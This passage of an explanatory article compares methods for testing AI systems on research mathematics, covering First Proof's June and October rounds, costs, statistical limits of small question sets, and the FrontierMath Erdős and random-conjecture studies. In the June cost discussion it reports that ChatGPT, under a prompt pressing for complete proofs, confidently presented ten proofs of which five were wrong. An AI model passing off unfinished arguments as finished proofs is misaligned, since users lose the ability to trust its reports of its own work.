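1. It consists of code that calls models, and any member of the public can use those models by 28 May.
2. It takes all ten problems at once and solves them in one shot within 24 hours.
3. It logs the text that goes into the models and everything they produce, including their reasoning.
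4. Its developers allow First Proof to publish the code, logs and answers.
5. It performs about as well as the best public models do with a single prompt.

The organisers set no limit on spending, so a team could buy as much computing as its system could use in a day.

Four systems took part. First Proof ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every problem at the highest reasoning setting, using a prompt that OpenAI supplied. The other three were the university harnesses: ProofCouncil, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Princeton's Momus. ProofCouncil used chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which Castelvecchi calls an "advisory council", to check and improve its answers.

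The tests ran from 28 May to 1 June. For each system, the organisers rented a fresh computer from Amazon's cloud service, copied the code and a file with the ten problems onto it, and started the program. The computer could send requests to the models and fetch papers from the web, but only the operator could connect to it. When the program finished or reached 24 hours, the organisers collected the answers and logs and shut the computer down. The models ran on the companies' servers, so renting the computers cost less than $35 in total.

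### What the organisers could vouch for

The teams finished their code without seeing the questions, so the code could not contain hints for particular problems. They could still practise on other problems, and Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that mathematicians had sent his team 30 practice problems within days.

The organisers also knew how many attempts each system had made, although "one shot" needed a more exact definition. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, ChatGPT's passing answer to the sixth problem came from a separate retry. ProofCouncil's entry for the same problem stayed blank after its server errors. The Momus team reported that at least four of its calls showed signs of a timeout or similar fault that had corrupted the run. A fairer rule would allow every system one rerun per problem after a documented server failure.

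Costs are the easiest thing to establish in such a test. The organisers had the bills for three systems and estimated Momus's cost from its logged tokens and Google's list prices.

Every question went to OpenAI or Google during the test, and ProofCouncil also called a model from Anthropic. The organisers could not see what happened on the companies' servers, and OpenAI did not offer GPT-5.5 Pro with zero data retention. This did little harm, because all the systems ran within five days and the questions became public nine days later. It would have mattered if the organisers had planned to test another system from the same company on the same questions a month later.

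Entrants also supplied the access keys their systems needed, and a key identifies the customer. A company that supplies the key to its own model could therefore recognise the test's requests and give them extra computing. This is unlikely, but an organiser can rule it out by buying access under a name the company does not know. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the organiser can avoid both problems by running it on their own machines.

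### What the rules excluded

The public-models rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company in the June test. Kevin Barreto told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing the laboratories' internal models, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

The rule suits the organisers' stated aim of informing mathematicians about systems they could use themselves, but the results may not show the best that AI can do, since a company may have a much stronger model that it has not released. The organisers could also send the same questions once to any unreleased model whose owner agrees, and list the result in a separate column. The code for that run would not be open and others could not repeat it, but the organisers would still know the prompt and the number of attempts.

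Participation also fell to four teams, whereas anyone with a computer could take part before. A test without human input doesn't measure how well a mathematician and a model work together. The community experiment is open to anyone and allows such collaboration, but its results are less reliable.

### Scores and bills in June

At least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The passes in the table follow the editors' decisions.

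| System | Problems solved | Cost | Cost per solved problem | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 | 22.9 hours |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 | 5.8 hours for nine problems |
| Momus | 1 | about $1,014 | about $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and solved the same five problems, though Castelvecchi ranks the harness higher. ProofCouncil solved the third and fifth problems, which ChatGPT failed, for $712 and $313.

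ProofCouncil spent 61% of its budget on three problems that it failed to solve. It solved four others for less than $90 each, but ChatGPT solved the same four for a combined $46. A sensible mathematician would therefore start with a single prompt and use a harness only for the problems that remain unsolved, but it is hard to tell which those are. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", which may have encouraged it to present unfinished arguments as finished ones. ChatGPT produced ten proofs for $117 and presented them confidently, so a user would have to find out which five were wrong.

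No system solved the fourth, eighth or tenth problem. Schmitt said that in some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea, and in others they had the right approach but could not work out the details. The referees' comments fit this account. ProofCouncil's attempt at the fourth problem had some of the author's ideas but not the most novel one. Its approach to the tenth was correct, but one referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the text.

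### Five systems in October

The organisers ran the third round between 2 and 5 October under the same 24-hour, one-shot rule. The scores for all five systems appear in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

| System | Developer | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | 9 |
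| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five left unanswered |
| Humanize | Academic and independent developers | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system, and costs had fallen sharply. First Proof reports $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra, or about $210 and $5 for each problem solved. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra but cost about $1,850 more. First Proof warns that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. ProofCouncil cost about $190 per question, which is affordable for a mathematician with a grant and one lemma to prove, but expensive for someone with fifty lemmas and no grant.

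A harness does not always help. MerLean, a harness that used Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. The conditions also differed, because Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web and the other two systems could not.

Humanize cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer it gave contained major errors. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are further behind in research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI measured a lag of roughly four months in May. Referees thought Humanize generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test does not show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the harness. Running Kimi K3 inside ProofCouncil, or Astra inside Humanize, would help separate the two.

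First Proof plans to test the two kinds of system separately in January 2027 to learn how the open-weight ones fail. If it gives the open-weight systems easier questions, it will learn more about their mistakes but will no longer be able to measure the gap between the two kinds.

### Why the June totals differ and the rounds do not compare

Seven is the four systems' combined total for June, and ProofCouncil's own total is six.

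In October, however, First Proof wrote that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round. This implies a June score of seven, which presumably includes the sixth problem, where ProofCouncil's entry was blank. The recorded decisions give it six in June, so on that count its score rose by three. The increase for OpenAI's model, from five to seven, matches the June record.

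The organisers changed the questions as well as the systems, so neither increase is a clean measure of progress. The page limit for human proofs rose from five to eight and then to 12. If a system had a 95% chance of getting each page right, it would complete a five-page proof correctly 77% of the time, an eight-page proof 66% of the time and a 12-page proof 54% of the time. An unchanged system could therefore lose a good part of its score just because the proofs were longer.

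The limits are maximums, though, and length is only a rough guide to difficulty. The October questions may also have been closer to published work than the June ones, which would have made them easier. The grading changed too, from four ratings to a score between −1 and 1.

The organisers could compare the difficulty of the two rounds by running an old system, GPT-5.5 Pro, on the new questions. It cannot have trained on problems first published in October. The run would cost about as much as in June, and referees would have to check ten more proofs. If it scored five again, readers could treat the two sets as roughly equal in difficulty. If it scored two, the newer systems would have improved by more than readers would infer from the totals.

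### How little ten questions settle

Suppose that a system would solve a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind. On ten such questions, its score varies by chance around *p* with a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/10).

The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, contains every value of *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. It runs from about 31% to 83% for a score of six out of ten. At *p* = 31%, for example, the standard deviation is almost 15 percentage points, so a score of 60% is about 1.96 standard deviations above *p*. The interval is about 0% to 28% for a score of zero, 40% to 89% for seven, and 60% to 98% for nine.

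ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine could be luck, because two systems that each solve 75% of such questions will differ by three or more on separate sets of ten about one time in five.

Comparing two systems on the same ten questions is more informative, because both face the same difficulties. The comparison depends on the questions that only one of them solved. If the systems are equally good, each of those questions is equally likely to have been solved by either one. In June, ProofCouncil solved five problems that Momus failed, and Momus solved none that ProofCouncil failed. With equally good systems, all five would favour the same one about 6% of the time (one in 16), which just misses the usual 5% standard even though the scores were six and one. In October, Astra solved seven problems that Humanize failed, with none the other way round. By the same calculation, this would happen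 by chance less than 2% of the time.

Ten questions can reveal a very large gap between systems but cannot rank systems of similar ability. To estimate a success rate near 60% to within ten percentage points, an organiser needs about 92 questions. With four entrants, referees would have to check 368 proofs, more than nine times as many as in June.

These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes randomly drawn questions. First Proof's organisers chose theirs for balance across fields and had already tried them on AI systems. Chance variation in the systems' answers adds further uncertainty, which only repeated runs can measure.

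### Many attempts and one announcement

In an open period, the number of solvers inflates the apparent success rate. Suppose 20 teams independently try a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it. The chance that all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. On ten such problems, the teams would together solve about nine, although a typical team would solve one.

Two independent teams that each solve 65% of problems would produce the same combined total of 88%. Many real teams use the same models and fail on the same problems, so the inflation is usually smaller than in this example, but nobody can correct for it without knowing how many teams tried. With four or five systems and a full list of failures, the inflation is small. In each of First Proof's two organiser-run rounds, all the systems together solved only one more problem than the best system alone.

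The same problem affects companies' announcements. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He said companies and researchers often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing they used and how much of the answer was already in the literature. He named First Proof's second round as an example of controlled evidence. Tao had a stake in the test because he was on the team behind the UCLA harness, but that system did not do especially well.

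If a company tries its model on a thousand open problems and announces ten solutions, each solution is new mathematics. But readers cannot tell whether a mathematician who gives the model one problem should expect an answer unless they also know that the company tried a thousand.

### A fixed list and a fixed budget

One reply to Tao is to choose the problems in advance and report the results on all of them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe solutions announced without the failures as "a numerator without a denominator". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures he considered the most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems that were still open. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026.

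Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

This design needs no encryption, because nobody has an answer to leak, but failures are harder to interpret. Human experts know how to solve First Proof's questions, so failing one shows a weakness in the system, whereas an Erdős problem may be too hard for anyone. Requiring formal proofs also adds work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, which took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written solution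 could cite.

Even a fixed budget can be hard to enforce. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when the test began, so the software used an older model's prices. Astra's true prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the nominal $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. The correction removed the run's most famous result from the score, Astra's disproof of the first problem on Bloom's list, which had cost $405. Erdős had posed that problem in 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

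Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which it did not count in the score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
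| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Without repeated runs, two solved problems against none would be weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. But Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so a model of equal ability would very probably have solved it in its one attempt. A single attempt can also miss a problem that a model is able to solve. On each of the last two problems, one attempt by Astra would more likely than not have failed. First Proof's one-shot scores must partly reflect this kind of luck.

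By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) separately labels solutions from the official runs, from Epoch AI's other attempts and from outsiders, which is a good model for any organiser. The 17 solutions matter to mathematicians however they were found, but their total should not be treated as a score, because the outsiders did not work under the fixed budget and the list does not show how often they failed.

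### Conjectures drawn at random

Bloom's list is fair to the models because he fixed it before they ran, but it covers only the problems that one mathematician finds most important. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a random sample in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints and used AI models to remove those already settled, which left 1,924. They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that a paper with a dozen conjectures counted no more than one with a single conjecture.

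GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures. The more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the 118 left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the 92 still unresolved after that. The prompt for the first attempt said that a false claim was far worse than an admission of failure, roughly the opposite of OpenAI's instruction to ChatGPT in June. In total, the models claimed to settle 125 conjectures, 55 with proofs and 70 with counterexamples. The median cost of an attempt was below $2 at every stage.

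No expert checked the claims. A new copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them, but it may make the same errors as the copy that wrote the argument. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading either figure as a rate of newly solved problems.

Their own review gives further reasons for caution. About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts were standard objects that a specialist would try at once. In one case the model offered the trivial group, which has a single element and which the conjecture's proposers had presumably meant to exclude. Nine of the accepted proofs concerned conjectures that later preprints had settled, although three of the nine contained an independent argument.

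The models claimed success on 63% of the random conjectures, while the best model solved 3% of Bloom's. Weaker checking accounts for part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the problems themselves, because nobody has seriously tried to prove many of the conjectures in new papers. Reports of success rates on "open problems" therefore need to identify the problems used.

First Proof could adopt the random draw. The organisers could ask an author for every lemma in a forthcoming paper and pick one at random, instead of asking for one suitable question. Some of the questions would be dull or easy, but the score would estimate how many lemmas in such papers the systems can prove, which is closer to what a working mathematician wants to know.

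### What each kind of test can show

An open period suits organisers who need a broad search for the best any system can do. Organisers who want to follow progress over several years need private questions, and those who want to know what a particular system does unaided have to run it themselves.

| | Public open period | Private question set | Organiser-run test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems it can cover | Any, including unreleased models | Those that the holder of the questions agrees to test | Those that meet the organiser's rules |
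| Whether people helped | Only as far as solvers keep honest records | Known to the holder if the holder runs the system | Known, apart from what happens on company servers |
| Failed attempts | Mostly unknown | Known to the holder, who may not publish them | Known and published |
| Cost of a success | The solver's own figure, if any | Measurable if the holder runs the system | Measured and published |
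| Whether the answers changed | Checkable with a salted hash | A matter of trust, unless the holder publishes a hash | Checkable only if the organiser posts a hash before the runs |
| Whether the questions are fair | Outsiders can judge from the first day | Outsiders cannot judge | Outsiders can judge after the results |
| Who may see the questions early | Companies whose models the organiser tries beforehand | Every company whose model the holder tests | Every company whose models the entrants call |
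| Comparison with later models | Needs new questions | Possible while the questions stay secret | Needs new questions and an old system run on them |
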